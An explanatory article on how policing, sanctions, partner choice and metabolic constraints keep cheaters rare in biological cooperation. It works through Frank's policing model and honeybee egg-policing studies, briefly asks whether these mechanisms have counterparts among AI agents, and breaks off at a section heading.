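# Policing, sanctions and metabolic constraints that keep cheaters rare, in biology and among AI agents

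## What cheating and enforcement mean in biology

In evolutionary biology, cooperation is behaviour that benefits another individual and that natural selection favours at least partly because of that benefit. It occurs among genes, cells, animals and whole species. A cooperator uses energy or other resources to produce a benefit that others share. A cheater gains fitness (reproductive success) by taking a benefit that others produce while contributing less than they do. Because cheaters save those resources, they tend to out-reproduce the cooperators around them, and the shared benefit can disappear. Biologists have found several mechanisms that keep cheaters in check: group members police one another, hosts cut off partners that deliver little, and some organisms have a metabolism that makes cheating harm the cheater. Populations of AI agents (AI models that act through tools over many steps)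 may face a similar problem, which raises the question of whether any of these mechanisms has a workable counterpart there.

### Cooperators, cheaters and the goods they share

The words "because of that benefit" exclude by-products from the definition of cooperation. West and Griffin (2024), in *Microbial Primer*, use the example of elephant dung. Dung beetles depend on it, but elephants did not evolve to produce it for beetles, so it is a by-product. Two strains of bacteria that live on each other's waste are not cooperating either, unless one of them evolves to make extra waste because it gets more back.

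Bacteria cooperate mostly by secreting useful molecules. These molecules are public goods because any neighbouring cell can use them, whereas a private good can be used only by its maker. *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that infects the lungs of people with cystic fibrosis, can get iron through either kind of good. It secretes siderophores, molecules that scavenge iron for any cell nearby. West and Griffin describe how, over years of infection, cells that take up siderophores but don't make them displace the cells that do. Once no cells make siderophores, the bacteria also lose the ability to take them up, and they switch to a second system that draws iron from haem through a receptor on the cell's surface. This private system seems to be less efficient, but neighbours cannot exploit it.

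The word "cheater" implies no intent. Ghoul, Griffin and West (2013), in *Toward an evolutionary definition of cheating*, defend the term against the complaint that it does, and define it formally. Leeks, West and Ghoul (2021), in *The evolution of cheating in viruses*, describe an experimental test in which researchers grow the suspected cheater and the cooperator separately, then together. The cooperator should do better than the cheater when each grows alone. In the mixture, the cheater should do better than the cooperator, and the cooperator should do worse than it did alone.

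Some biologists want a stricter definition of cheating. Megan Frederickson, quoted in The Scientist's *Cooperation and Cheating*, would reserve the word for individuals whose ancestors cooperated. By that definition, a cuckoo that lays its eggs in a warbler's nest is a parasite, not a cheater. A cheater also differs from a merely poor partner in that it gains from contributing less. A bacterium that does little for its host may simply be ineffective. *Cheaters must prosper* (2015), a review of cooperation between species, found many reports of low-quality partners but very little fitness data showing that any of them gained by it.

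### How a cheater spreads

The public goods game from economics illustrates the basic problem. Ten cells each start with one unit of resource. Cooperators put their unit into a common pot, while cheaters keep theirs. The pot then triples in value, and all ten cells share it equally.

With ten cooperators, every cell ends with 3 units. If one cell cheats, the other nine contribute 9 units, which become 27, and each of the ten cells receives 2.7. The cheater also has the unit it kept, so it ends with 3.7. It has gained 0.7, and each of the others has lost 0.3. If contributions are multiplied by M and shared equally among N cells, a contributor gets back M/N of each unit it puts in. Here M/N is 0.3. Whenever it is below 1, a cell ends with more if it keeps its unit, whatever the others do.

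Now suppose a large, well-mixed culture starts with the same proportions, and cells reproduce in proportion to their payoff. Cheaters rise from 10% to 13% of the population in one generation and to 49% after six. Over those six generations, the average payoff falls from 2.8 to 2.0, and it keeps falling toward 1, the payoff each cell gets when nobody contributes.

All of this depends on mixing. If cooperators shared only with cooperators they would get 3 units each, and cheaters left to themselves would get 1. Relatedness, written r, measures how far a population departs from random mixing: it is how much more likely than chance two individuals are to share the same gene variants. Krupp and Maciejewski (2022), in *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice*, give the usual formula:

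r = (Q − Q̄) / (1 − Q̄)

Q is the probability that the helper and the recipient carry identical copies of a gene variant, and Q̄ is the same probability for two random members of the population. If Q is 0.6 and Q̄ is 0.2, r is 0.5. Clones have an r of 1, and individuals no more genetically alike than two random members of the population have an r of 0.

Hamilton's rule states that selection favours helping when rB > C, where r is the relatedness between helper and recipient, B is the benefit to the recipient and C is the loss to the helper. In the ten-cell game, a contributor loses a net 0.7 and the other nine gain 2.7 in total, so selection favours contributing once r exceeds about 0.26. West and Griffin cite genetic studies that put average relatedness in natural populations of *P. aeruginosa* at roughly 0.8. Relatedness is high because bacteria grow by dividing, so most sit next to their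 own clones. West and Griffin think relatedness is much lower in an infected lung, which would explain why siderophore makers lose there.

Relatives may also be competitors, which complicates Hamilton's rule. If the neighbours who lose out from an act of help are as closely related to the helper as the recipient is, Krupp and Maciejewski's calculation gives an effective relatedness (r) of zero, and helping does not evolve. *The general version of Hamilton's rule* (van Veelen, 2025) explains that theorists still argue about how general the rule is, but its simple form is enough for the cases here.

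### Three systems

Honeybees are the best-known case of insect policing. A colony has one queen and thousands of workers, all female, who raise the queen's brood. Their labour is the public good. Workers still have ovaries, however, and in bees, ants and wasps an unfertilised egg develops into a male, so a worker that has never mated can produce sons. The cheater is a worker that lays eggs while her sisters go on working. Honeybee societies are nonetheless among the most conflict-free that biologists know, according to *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation* (Ågren, Davies and Foster, 2019). High relatedness cannot explain this, since honeybee queens mate with many males and most workers are only half-sisters. Workers do much of the enforcing by removing one another's eggs.

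Legumes such as soybeans and clover cooperate with another species. Their roots grow nodules, small swellings that house bacteria called rhizobia. The rhizobia fix nitrogen, turning nitrogen gas into ammonia the plant needs, and the plant feeds them carbon compounds in return. Each new plant picks up its rhizobia from the soil rather than from its parent, so the partners do not share an interest in the plant's offspring. Several strains usually live on one plant, and all of them benefit when it is well nourished. A strain could therefore cheat by fixing little nitrogen and spending the plant's carbon on its own growth. The plant controls the carbon supply and can cut it off to a nodule.

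The third system is *Pseudomonas* in a flask where the main food is protein. Protein molecules are too large to enter the cell, so the bacteria secrete proteases, enzymes that cut protein into pieces outside it, and the pieces drift to nearby cells. Cells switch on protease production through quorum sensing, in which each cell releases a small molecule that builds up and triggers shared activities when the population is dense enough. A lasR mutant cannot respond to the main signal, so it makes little protease and eats what its neighbours have digested. These cells have no equivalent of a queen or a host to control them, and biologists disagree about whether the cooperators actively poison the mutants or whether the mutants hurt themselves by losing a private benefit along with the public one.

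### Who acts, when, and on what information

Enforcement is any action or arrangement that lowers the payoff of cheating, including policing and sanctions. Partner choice and metabolic constraints can also lower that payoff, but they work differently enough to need separate names.

| Mechanism | Who acts | When | On what information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policing | Members of the cheater's own group | During or after the cheating | Traces of the act, such as a worker's egg |
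| Sanction | A host or other resource holder | During the partnership | How much the partner delivers |
| Partner choice | An individual in search of a partner | Before the interaction | Signals, or memory of earlier dealings |
| Metabolic constraint | Nobody | As soon as the cheating trait appears | None |

The last column probably matters most. A host that applies sanctions doesn't need to recognise cheaters. It only has to detect what it receives from a partner, so it will treat an unlucky cooperator as harshly as a cheater. Police need some way to tell a cheater's act from an innocent one. Partner choice depends on a reputation or a signal. For example, a reef fish is less likely to return to a cleaner that bit it instead of eating its parasites, but a newcomer has no such experience to go on.

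A metabolic constraint is a feature of metabolism or gene regulation that keeps the burden of cooperating low or makes a cheater lose a private benefit. For instance, a cell may build the shared product from a nutrient it has in surplus. Or one gene may affect several traits (pleiotropy), so that a mutant cannot drop the burdensome public trait without also losing something it needs. Cheaters cannot get around these constraints by deception, but pleiotropy only penalizes cheating that involves the linked gene, and a mutation elsewhere may avoid the penalty.

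Enforcement places a burden on the enforcer. A legume that cuts off a useless nodule saves its own carbon, but in a group of equals, each member can become a second-order free rider, cooperating while leaving the enforcing to others. Ågren and colleagues therefore expect enforcement to be less of a burden where power is unequal, either because one party is much stronger, as a host is, or because a majority can overrule an individual.

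These categories do leak. Ågren and colleagues list legume sanctions under partner choice, since they sort mechanisms by effect and not by timing. Their measure is the selfishness that an enforcer experiences:

y(a) = Σ βᵢ(a) zᵢ(a)

Here a is the enforcer's investment in enforcement, zᵢ is how selfish partner i is, and βᵢ is how strongly the enforcer interacts with that partner. Enforcement is whatever makes y, the selfishness the enforcer experiences, fall as a rises. For example, a host with two equally important partners, one entirely cooperative (z = 0) and one rather selfish (z = 0.8), experiences y = 0.4. It can lower y to 0.08 by having nine tenths of its interactions with the cooperative partner, or to 0.1 by keeping the shares equal and forcing the selfish partner's z down to 0.2. The first route changes β, as do both cutting off a nodule and choosing a partner in advance. The timing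 still matters to anyone designing such a system, because a sanction can respond to conduct that no screening at the start would have revealed.

### Is enforcement everywhere?

Ågren and colleagues claim that enforcement plays a central role at every level of life, from genomes to partnerships between species. This is most surprising inside the cell, where genes share an interest in the organism's survival because they die with it. In a blog post about how the paper came about, also called *Enforcement is central to the evolution of cooperation*, Ågren writes that he and Foster first expected this shared interest to keep genes cooperating, but came to think that shared interest is rarely enough. Around half of the human genome derives from transposable elements, stretches of DNA that copy themselves to new places in the genome at the host's expense.

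One of these is the P element, which biologists first noticed in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* in the 1970s, because matings between males that carried it and females that lacked it produced defective offspring. In less than 40 years, American populations of the fly evolved a defence, small RNA molecules that silence the element. The P element has since entered a related species, *D. simulans*, where it causes sterility and deformities. Several strains already appear able to silence it.

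The other example is *Wolbachia*, bacteria that live inside insect cells and pass from mother to offspring through the egg. Males don't pass them on. In the great eggfly butterfly, *Wolbachia* kills male eggs, and males can fall to a few percent of the population as a result. But a variant of one of the butterfly's own genes lets males survive, and it can spread and suppress the killing within a few generations.

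Both cases are good evidence that suppression can evolve fast once a selfish element does serious damage, but weaker evidence that enforcement is central everywhere. Ågren and colleagues acknowledge that their review can only count systems in which somebody has looked for enforcement. They added mathematical models partly to fill this gap, and enforcement evolved in every system they modelled over a wide range of conditions, though less readily when it greatly reduced the enforcer's fitness. The models show that enforcement could evolve widely, but not how often it is the main thing that keeps cooperation going. West and Griffin consider mechanisms other than relatedness to be relatively rare in bacteria, and Ågren and colleagues accept that relatedness is the main reason for cooperation in microbial groups. Enforcement is also not a complete alternative to relatedness, because policing reduces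 the enforcer's own fitness and sometimes evolves only because it helps the enforcer's relatives.

Ågren and colleagues define enforcement as any action that evolves, at least in part, to reduce selfish behaviour within a cooperative alliance. This includes partner choice, rewards and even the suicide of precancerous cells. Engelhardt and Taborsky objected in 2020 that the definition was too broad. According to Ågren, Davies and Foster's *Reply*, the two critics agreed that enforcement is central but held that the word ordinarily means manipulation by force, at the receiver's expense. They also thought it essential to separate manipulation by harm from manipulation by help.

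The reply to the first point is that the everyday meaning would include predators and parasites, which have nothing to do with maintaining cooperation. That seems right. On the second point, Ågren and colleagues give the example of the mammalian gut, where the host can feed helpful microbes or poison harmful ones, with exactly the same effect on the balance between them. But the two methods differ in the resources they require. A host that rewards cooperators must keep supplying rewards when everyone cooperates, whereas a host that threatens harm may need few resources once nobody cheats. The critics also have a point about the main claim, because the more mechanisms the word includes, the less surprising it is to find one of them at every level of life.

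### Keeping cheaters rare and eliminating them

Cheaters can persist in a population even when enforcement works well, because mutation keeps producing new ones. If one cell division in a million creates a cheater, and enforcement causes cheaters to leave 10% fewer offspring than cooperators, their share settles at about the mutation rate divided by that 10% disadvantage, or one cell in 100,000. Stronger enforcement lowers that share but does not bring it to zero.

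Cheaters can also persist alongside cooperators when their relative fitness rises as they become rarer, as in cases West and Griffin describe. This doesn't happen in the ten-cell game, where cheaters take over completely. The two types can coexist if cooperators keep slightly more of the product than their neighbours get, and if extra food matters less to a well-fed cell. While cheaters are few, food is plentiful and a cell does better by saving the resources that production uses. As cheaters spread, food runs short and the cooperator's small private share becomes more valuable. The population settles at a mixture of the two without enforcement, though cheaters may be common in it.

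Enforcement can nearly eliminate cheating. The bobtail squid houses light-producing bacteria, *Vibrio fischeri*, in a special organ and acquires them afresh from the sea in every generation. It has several ways of keeping out other species and acting against bacteria that give no light, and Ågren and colleagues report that these seem to remove nearly all selfish behaviour. Such success is hard to detect, because an observer who finds only cooperators may conclude that there was never any conflict. Experimenters therefore have to provoke the cheating themselves. Superb fairy-wrens are small Australian birds in which some adults help to raise others' young. When researchers prevented helpers from helping, breeding males punished them.

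## When it pays to police others

A male fairy-wren that punishes an idle helper uses time and energy he could have spent on his own young. Natural selection favours such punishment only if enough of the benefit comes back to him or his relatives. In 1995 the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank published a model in *Nature* of when selection favours policing. Surprisingly, policing spreads more easily in the model when group members are distantly related than when they are close kin.

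### Frank's model

Frank (1996), in *Policing and group cohesion when resources vary*, explains the reasoning, starting with a group that has no policing. Its members compete for shares of a common resource. Member i has a level of selfishness zᵢ, the group's average is z, and the member's fitness is:

w = (zᵢ / z)(1 − z)

The first factor is the member's share. A member twice as selfish as the average takes twice the average share. The second is the total available to share, which shrinks as the group becomes more selfish, as a pasture yields less when every herder overgrazes it.

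Suppose a member becomes slightly more selfish, by an amount e. Its relatives in the group tend to carry the same gene variant, so the group's average rises too, by re. The member's share therefore grows by a proportion of only (1 − r)e/z, while the group's output falls by a proportion re/(1 − z). Selfishness stops increasing when these are equal, which happens at:

z = 1 − r

All members are then equally selfish, so each has a fitness of 1 − z, which is simply r.

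Frank's r measures how related a member is to its whole group, including itself, so it differs slightly from the relatedness between two individuals in Hamilton's rule and can't fall to zero. In a randomly formed group of N individuals, r is 1/N. A group of four strangers has an r of 0.25, so selfishness settles at 0.75 and the group produces a quarter of what it could. With an r of 0.75, selfishness settles at 0.25 and the group produces three quarters.

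Frank then lets members invest in policing. Member i invests aᵢ, the group's average is a, and each unit invested costs c. Policing puts a fraction a of the resource under fair division and leaves the rest to competition:

w = [a − c·aᵢ + (1 − a)(zᵢ/z)] · [1 − (1 − a)z]

The first bracket is the member's fair share of the policed part plus its competitive share of the rest, minus what it gives up to do the policing. The second bracket is the group's output, now reduced only by the selfishness that policing doesn't suppress.

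Would policing spread in a population that had none? Take a rare mutant that invests a small amount δ. Because some of its group mates are relatives with the same variant, the group's average investment is rδ. Everyone is still equally selfish, so zᵢ/z is 1 and the first bracket becomes 1 − cδ. With z at 1 − r, the second bracket becomes r[1 + δ(1 − r)]. The mutant's fitness is therefore:

w = r · (1 − cδ) · [1 + δ(1 − r)]

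Non-policing individuals have a fitness of r. For small δ, the mutant does better than that if 1 − r is greater than c, or in Frank's form:

r < 1 − c

The formula gives these results for a mutant that invests 0.1 in policing:

| Relatedness to the group (r) | Fitness without policing | Mutant's change in fitness if c = 0.1 | Mutant's change in fitness if c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | +6.4% | +2.1% |
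| 0.75 | 0.75 | +1.5% | −2.6% |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | −0.5% | −4.5% |

Policing is more worthwhile among distant relatives, such as honeybee workers with many different fathers, than among close ones. Distant relatives have a lot of selfishness to suppress and low fitness to begin with, so even a small improvement justifies the effort. Among close relatives, self-restraint has already removed most of the selfishness, so the effort of policing is mostly wasted.

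Once policing can spread, selection in this model raises it until it is nearly complete. With r at 0.25 and c at 0.1, average fitness rises from 0.25 to 0.9, which is full output minus the 0.1 that policing uses up. But members remain just as selfish and put more and more effort into evading the policing, which cancels that effort out. As policing approaches its maximum, z rises toward (1 − r)/[r(1 − c)], or about 3.3 in this example, compared with 0.75 before. Frank compares this to a deep-sea fish, whose high internal pressure is harmless at depth but makes it explode at the surface. If policing suddenly stopped, such a group would do far worse than one that had never had any.

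Frank thought it unrealistic for selfishness to rise without limit, so he added a disadvantage to being selfish. Intermediate levels of policing and selfishness then became common. Selfishness often still rises when policing first appears, but it tends to fall once policing is so thorough that selfish effort brings almost no benefit.

The principle behind the model also applies beyond policing. In *Repression of competition and the evolution of cooperation*, Frank (2003) argues that when members have few opportunities to compete within their group, they can do better only by making the whole group more productive. He credits the idea to Leigh, who applied it to meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm. When meiosis is fair, each chromosome has the same chance of reaching the next generation, so a gene can leave more copies only by helping the organism have more offspring.

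### Objections to the model

In *The enforcement of cooperation by policing*, El Mouden, West and Gardner (2010) changed several of Frank's assumptions and concluded that policing may evolve less easily than biologists had thought.

Frank's formula multiplies the fitness an individual loses by policing by the group's output. When relatedness is low, selfishness is widespread and output is small, so individuals who police lose very little. The loss is therefore reduced in exactly the groups where Frank finds that policing spreads most easily. El Mouden and colleagues first removed this reduction, and selection then favoured policing only at intermediate relatedness.

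A simplified version (the author's own, not theirs) shows why. If the mutant's cost is a fixed amount cδ, subtracted from fitness at the end, policing spreads when:

r(1 − r) > c

The term 1 − r is the amount of selfishness to suppress, and r is the fraction of the benefit that returns to the police and their relatives. Close relatives have little selfishness to suppress, and in a large group of strangers, where there is plenty, whoever suppresses it gets almost none of the benefit. With c at 0.1, policing spreads only if r is between about 0.11 and 0.89, and with c above 0.25 it never spreads. In a group of 100 strangers, it spreads only if c is below about 0.01. Frank's own condition is hard to believe because it would let those 100 strangers evolve policing at almost any c below 1.

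Frank also assumed that a fully policed group is as productive as a fully cooperative one, apart from the resources spent on policing, even though its members put enormous effort into cheating. In reality, some of that effort would be lost to the group whether or not the cheating succeeded. When El Mouden and colleagues dropped this assumption, full policing no longer evolved.

Finally, they looked at where the offspring of a successful group end up. If they stay nearby and compete with their relatives, a more productive group gains less from its extra offspring. This competition made it harder for policing to evolve, and so did larger groups. Policing was also easier to maintain than to establish, so two populations under the same conditions could differ because policing had once become common in only one of them.

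These objections change the range of conditions under which policing evolves, but they don't undermine Frank's central point that selection can favour policing where it doesn't favour restraint. Ågren and colleagues found the same thing in their model of early replicators, molecules that copied themselves inside a shared cell. The replicators' shared interest in the cell was too weak to produce much cooperation directly, but strong enough to favour enforcement, which then made a high level of cooperation possible.

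Kümmerli (2011), in *A Test of Evolutionary Policing Theory with Data from Human Societies*, looked for Frank's pattern in the 26 cantons of Switzerland, which run their own police forces under the same federal criminal code. He had no genetic data, so he built a similarity index from each canton's population size and share of foreigners, on the theory that people still respond to cues that once indicated kinship. Cantons with less similar residents spent more per person on police and, at a given level of spending, had more crime. Basel-Stadt, where 31.5% of residents were foreigners, spent about 770 francs per resident and recorded 109 crimes per 1,000 residents. Appenzell Innerrhoden, with 10% foreigners, spent about 240 francs per resident and recorded 27 crimes per 1,000.

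In any single year, the cantons that spent more on police also had more crime, probably because crime leads to spending. Kümmerli therefore compared changes between 2005 and 2007. Crime fell on average in the 16 cantons that increased spending and rose in the six that reduced it, although the difference was only just significant (P = 0.038 on a one-tailed test). This is weak support for the biological theory. The similarity index could easily reflect how urban a canton is, and cities have more crime and more police for many reasons unrelated to kinship.

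### Who pays for enforcement?

An animal that polices its group gets no compensation for the effort. Second-order free riders, the members that don't police, get the same protection without that effort. If they replace the members that police, cheaters can return. The group could punish members that fail to punish, but that also takes effort, so members can free-ride on it too.

The problem remains even when punishing leaves the punisher better off. According to Henrich and Boyd (2001), Boyd and Richerson (1992) found in *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups* that this kind of punishment may spread at first but can't rise above a modest frequency. A plausible reason is that the first few punishers benefit from changing how cheaters behave, but once there are enough of them, one more would lose just as much by punishing and change very little.

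In the ten-cell game, a cooperator gives up a net 0.7 units however many others cheat, but punishing uses up resources only when there is somebody to punish. A punisher's disadvantage relative to other cooperators therefore shrinks as cheaters become rare. *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis and colleagues, 2003) uses this asymmetry to explain why people punish cheaters even when they will never meet them again. When cheaters are rare, a modest advantage for groups that contain punishers can make up for the punishers' small disadvantage. This explains how punishment could last better than it explains how it began, because the first punishers would face a population full of cheaters.

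Much enforcement in nature avoids the problem because it benefits the enforcer directly. Many ants protect aphids from predators and drink their sugary honeydew. Ågren and colleagues note that when aphids provide too little honeydew, the ants may leave or even eat them. An ant that eats a poor supplier gets a meal, so it needs no reward from other ants. Similarly, a bumblebee that abandons a plant with little nectar avoids wasting effort on it.

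Some enforcement takes almost no resources because it removes the opportunity to compete. Most animals inherit their mitochondria, the structures that supply a cell with energy, only from their mother. Mitochondria from two parents therefore never meet in the offspring and can't evolve to outcompete each other in ways that harm the cell. This means the cell doesn't need to monitor which mitochondria are selfish. Based on their modelling, Ågren and colleagues suggest that inheritance from one parent could have evolved for this reason, though they accept that other factors may have contributed.

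Enforcement can also be a by-product. A worker insect might destroy another worker's egg because the two are competing to reproduce. The colony benefits, but the behaviour would have evolved without that benefit. Ågren and colleagues don't count this as enforcement in the strict sense, since it didn't evolve to reduce selfishness. The distinction hardly matters for the second-order problem, because individuals that gain directly from policing aren't tempted to leave it to others.

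Differences in strength help too. In another version of his model, Frank gave some members more resources than others and let each one adjust its policing accordingly. A member whose resources differ from the average by α ends up investing:

a + α/c

When policing takes few resources (small c), small differences in resources lead to large differences in behaviour. In Frank's example, c is 0.1, and half the group (the strong) has 7.5% more resources than average while the other half (the weak) has 7.5% less. The strong invest twice the average in policing and the weak invest nothing. The weak are second-order free riders, but they don't displace the strong, because the strong use only their surplus for policing and everyone ends up with the same fitness. Frank obtained this result numerically. For larger differences, he conjectured that members below some cutoff don't police at all.

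### Punishment can enforce anything

Boyd and Richerson's title includes the words "or anything else" because punishment can sustain a rule whether or not it is useful. If a group punishes everyone who breaks a rule, and also everyone who fails to join in the punishing, members do best to obey. Imagine a group in which each member must use one unit of resources each season on a ritual that helps nobody. The others take three units from anyone who refuses, and three from anyone who declines to punish a refuser. As long as punishing takes less than three units, each member does better to perform the ritual and enforce it, even if all of them would be better off without it.

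A rule that harms the group can persist in the same way, so stable enforcement is no evidence that the enforced behaviour is good for anyone. Frank's policing is safer in this respect only because his model assumes that policing just makes the division of resources fairer, and that a fairer division always raises the group's output. Punishment in general is not limited to enforcing behaviour that helps the group.

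### Deterring cheaters and removing them

Enforcement can reduce cheating through deterrence or removal. Deterrence works on a target that adjusts its behaviour, such as an animal that stops cheating because it expects a penalty. Removal reduces the number of descendants the target leaves, whether or not it changes its behaviour.

Cancer is a clear case for removing cheaters, because a mutated cell that divides too fast can't change its behavior in response to consequences. Animal cells carry genes that trigger the cell's death when its DNA is damaged. Humans have one copy of one such gene, TP53, and elephants have several. Ågren and colleagues report that elephant cells kill themselves after DNA damage at a much higher rate than human cells, which may explain why elephants die of cancer less often than people despite having far more cells that could become cancerous.

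For deterrence to work, cheating must have a negative expected payoff. If p is the chance of detection, F is the penalty and g is the gain from cheating, then:

p × F > g

A larger penalty can make up for poor detection, but it can't exceed what the cheater has. In the ten-cell game, a single cheater gains 0.7 units by cheating. If its neighbours detect one cheat in ten, the penalty must exceed 7 units to deter cheating, but the cheater ends the game with only 3.7. Even if the neighbours confiscate everything, they must detect at least 19% of cheats, because 0.7 is 19% of 3.7.

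Removal follows much the same arithmetic as deterrence, in that cheaters become rarer if they lose more offspring to enforcement, on average, than they gain by cheating. Deterrence works only if the target knows about the threat or can learn about it from experience, but once it works, the enforcer seldom has to carry out the threat. Removal works even on a target that understands nothing, but the enforcer has to act against every new cheater that mutation produces, and cheating declines only if offspring inherit the tendency to cheat.

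Over many generations, removal can have an effect that resembles deterrence, even though no individual learns to avoid cheating. If enforcers reliably destroy whatever cheaters gain, selection favours individuals that don't waste effort on cheating.

### Why some cheating remains

Checking for cheaters takes effort, and this limits how rare enforcement can make them. The arithmetic that follows is the author's own. Suppose a check costs the enforcer k, and a caught cheat saves it L. If a fraction q of the individuals it checks are cheating, an average check saves qL. Checking therefore pays only when:

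q > k/L

If k is 1 and L is 50, checking is worthwhile only while more than 2% of individuals cheat. Below that level, an enforcer does better by stopping, and cheating can rise again. If enforcers check only when it is worthwhile, cheating therefore tends to stay at around 2% or fluctuate around it. If a check detects only half of the cheats, the threshold doubles to 4%.

The threshold also depends on who receives the savings. A host that keeps all 50 units has reason to keep checking until cheating falls to 2%. In a group of ten unrelated equals, the member who checks does all the work but receives only a tenth of the savings, or 5 units, so it has reason to stop once cheating falls to 20%. This is the second-order free-rider problem again, and it suggests that a single powerful enforcer should tolerate much less cheating than a group of equals would.

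Harsher penalties may not help either. Suppose cheaters can judge their chances of being caught, and enforcers can judge how common cheating is, a situation game theorists call an inspection game. Cheaters are indifferent between cheating and cooperating when the chance of detection is g/F. If the gain g is 2 and the penalty F is 10, that happens when enforcers check 20% of the time. Doubling the penalty to 20 lets enforcers check only 10% of the time, but cheating still settles at 2% because this level depends only on k and L.

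Cheating will fall further only if checking takes less effort or enforcers keep checking when the effort outweighs the benefit. A host that can measure a partner's contribution simply by receiving it has a k close to zero. A lineage with an inherited habit of checking will keep checking for generations after cheaters have become too rare to justify the effort. But if the habit reduces fitness overall, selection will gradually weaken it, and cheaters will eventually be able to spread.

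## How insect workers stop each other from breeding

Honeybee workers keep checking for cheaters even though very few workers lay eggs. In a hive of 35,000 workers, only three or four may be laying, and the others eat nearly all of those eggs. Biologists have compared breeding by workers across more than a hundred species of bees, wasps and ants, which makes this the best-studied policing in nature. They agree that workers police each other, but they still disagree about why this behavior evolved.

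### Why workers can have sons

Sex in these insects depends on whether sperm fertilises the egg, a system called haplodiploidy. Fertilised eggs have two sets of chromosomes, one from each parent, and develop into females, while unfertilised eggs have only one set, from the mother, and develop into males. A male therefore has no father, and all his sperm carry the same genes because he has only one set to pass on.

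Honeybee workers can produce sons without mating, as can workers in many other species. Turner, Bell-Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *Larger colony sizes favour greater division of labour between queens and workers*, classified 546 species of ant. In 47% of them, workers can produce only males, and in 11% they can produce offspring of both sexes. In the remaining 42%, workers are completely sterile, so they can't cheat by breeding.

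Other workers can't recover the labour that a laying worker withholds from the colony, but they can make sure that she gets no sons.

### How workers find and remove the eggs

A honeybee worker that lays an egg puts it in a cell of the comb, where it takes about three days to hatch. During that time other workers inspect the egg, and if they don't recognise it as the queen's, they eat it.

Biologists understand fairly well how workers of *Camponotus floridanus*, a carpenter ant from Florida, tell the queen's eggs from those of other workers. The ants and their eggs are coated in waxy compounds called hydrocarbons. Moore and Liebig (2010) report in *Mechanisms of social regulation change across colony development in an ant* that eggs from the queen of a large colony carry a set of shorter-chained hydrocarbons that worker-laid eggs lack. When experimenters coated worker-laid eggs with a queen's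 hydrocarbons, workers destroyed fewer of them. The queen has a similar mixture on her body, and its concentration rises with the rate at which she lays, so it is a fairly reliable sign of her fertility. It is less clear how honeybees tell the two kinds of egg apart, which Ratnieks and Wenseleers list as an open question in *Altruism in insect societies and beyond*.

Some ants attack workers that lay eggs. In certain species the attacks shrink the worker's ovaries and so stop her from laying again, whereas eating her eggs does not. *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004) describes other species in which the attackers mutilate a worker they catch laying.

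In small colonies, the queen often polices the workers. The queen of the Asian paper wasp *Polistes chinensis* kills up to 70% of the eggs her workers lay. A single honeybee queen can't monitor 50,000 workers, but the workers can police each other, because the number of police grows with the number of possible cheaters.

Ratnieks and Visscher showed in 1989 that honeybee workers police each other by removing worker-laid eggs. Ratnieks describes the method in *Male Production*, a set of lecture slides. The researchers took queen-laid eggs from colonies with a queen and worker-laid eggs from colonies without one. They used forceps to move the eggs into neighbouring cells for raising males, then placed the comb in a third colony, behind a mesh that kept its queen away. An hour later, workers had removed many of the worker-laid eggs and left the queen-laid ones. All 15 colonies in the study discriminated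 against worker-laid eggs, and fewer than 1 in 100 of those eggs survived to develop.

This experiment used eggs moved between hives, so it could not show how often workers lay in an undisturbed colony. Visscher (1996), in *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, measured that by collecting 1,950 newly laid male eggs from four full-sized colonies. He chose queens with an unusual form of one enzyme. A new egg contains only its mother's form, so an egg with a different form had to come from a worker. After correcting for workers that shared the queen's form, he estimated that workers had laid 2.75% of the eggs he collected within two hours, but only 0.29% of those remaining after a night of 16 hours.

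To estimate how many eggs workers had originally laid, Visscher timed how quickly workers removed 92 worker-laid eggs. About 2.6% of the remaining eggs disappeared each minute, so half were gone after 27 minutes and about 96% after two hours. With a correction for these removals, both sets of collections suggest that workers lay roughly 7% of a colony's male eggs, though the true figure could be between about 4% and 14%.

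Very few of the workers' eggs become adults. In an earlier study, Visscher used queens that carried two copies of a gene variant for pale body colour and had mated with normal males. All the queens' sons were pale, but half of the workers' sons had the normal colour. He counted the normal-coloured males, doubled the number to include the workers' pale sons, and found that about one adult male in a thousand was a worker's son.

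The removal rate can't stay constant, because at 2.6% per minute practically no egg would survive three days. Some eggs evidently become more acceptable to workers with time, or were more acceptable from the start. An egg is safe once it hatches, because workers treat larvae from queen-laid and worker-laid eggs the same way.

### Whose sons should a worker raise?

Frank's model explains why policing can spread among distant relatives, who show little restraint themselves. Honeybee workers have a further reason to police, because haplodiploidy makes a worker more closely related to the queen's sons than to the sons of most other workers.

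A randomly chosen gene copy in a worker has a 1/2 chance of having come from her mother, the queen. If it did, any given son of the queen has a 1/2 chance of inheriting the same copy. A worker's relatedness to the queen's sons, her brothers, is therefore 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

Now suppose the queen has mated with k males, each of which fathers an equal share of the workers. A second worker can carry the same copy by either of two routes:

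- It came from the queen (1/2), and the queen passed it to the second worker too (1/2). This contributes 1/4.
- It came from the father (1/2), and the second worker has the same father (1/k). All of a male's daughters receive the same genes from him, so this contributes 1/(2k).

Relatedness between workers is the sum, 1/4 + 1/(2k). The second worker passes any given copy to a son with a chance of 1/2, so a worker's relatedness to another worker's son is half of that:

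r = 1/8 + 1/(4k)

| Number of fathers (k) | Between workers | To her own sons | To the queen's sons | To other workers' sons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

If the workers in a colony share one father, a worker should prefer her sisters' sons to the queen's. If they have two fathers, she should be indifferent, and if they have more than two, she should prefer the queen's sons. She is always most closely related to her own sons. A honeybee worker therefore benefits both from laying eggs and from stopping her sisters from laying them.

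The benefit of policing can be large. If a queen has mated with ten males, a worker that eats another worker's egg gains 0.1 in relatedness when one of the queen's sons is raised instead. Eating five such eggs benefits her genes as much as producing a son of her own. She also gets a meal from each egg, which should make it less tempting to leave policing to others.

### Does relatedness predict which species police?

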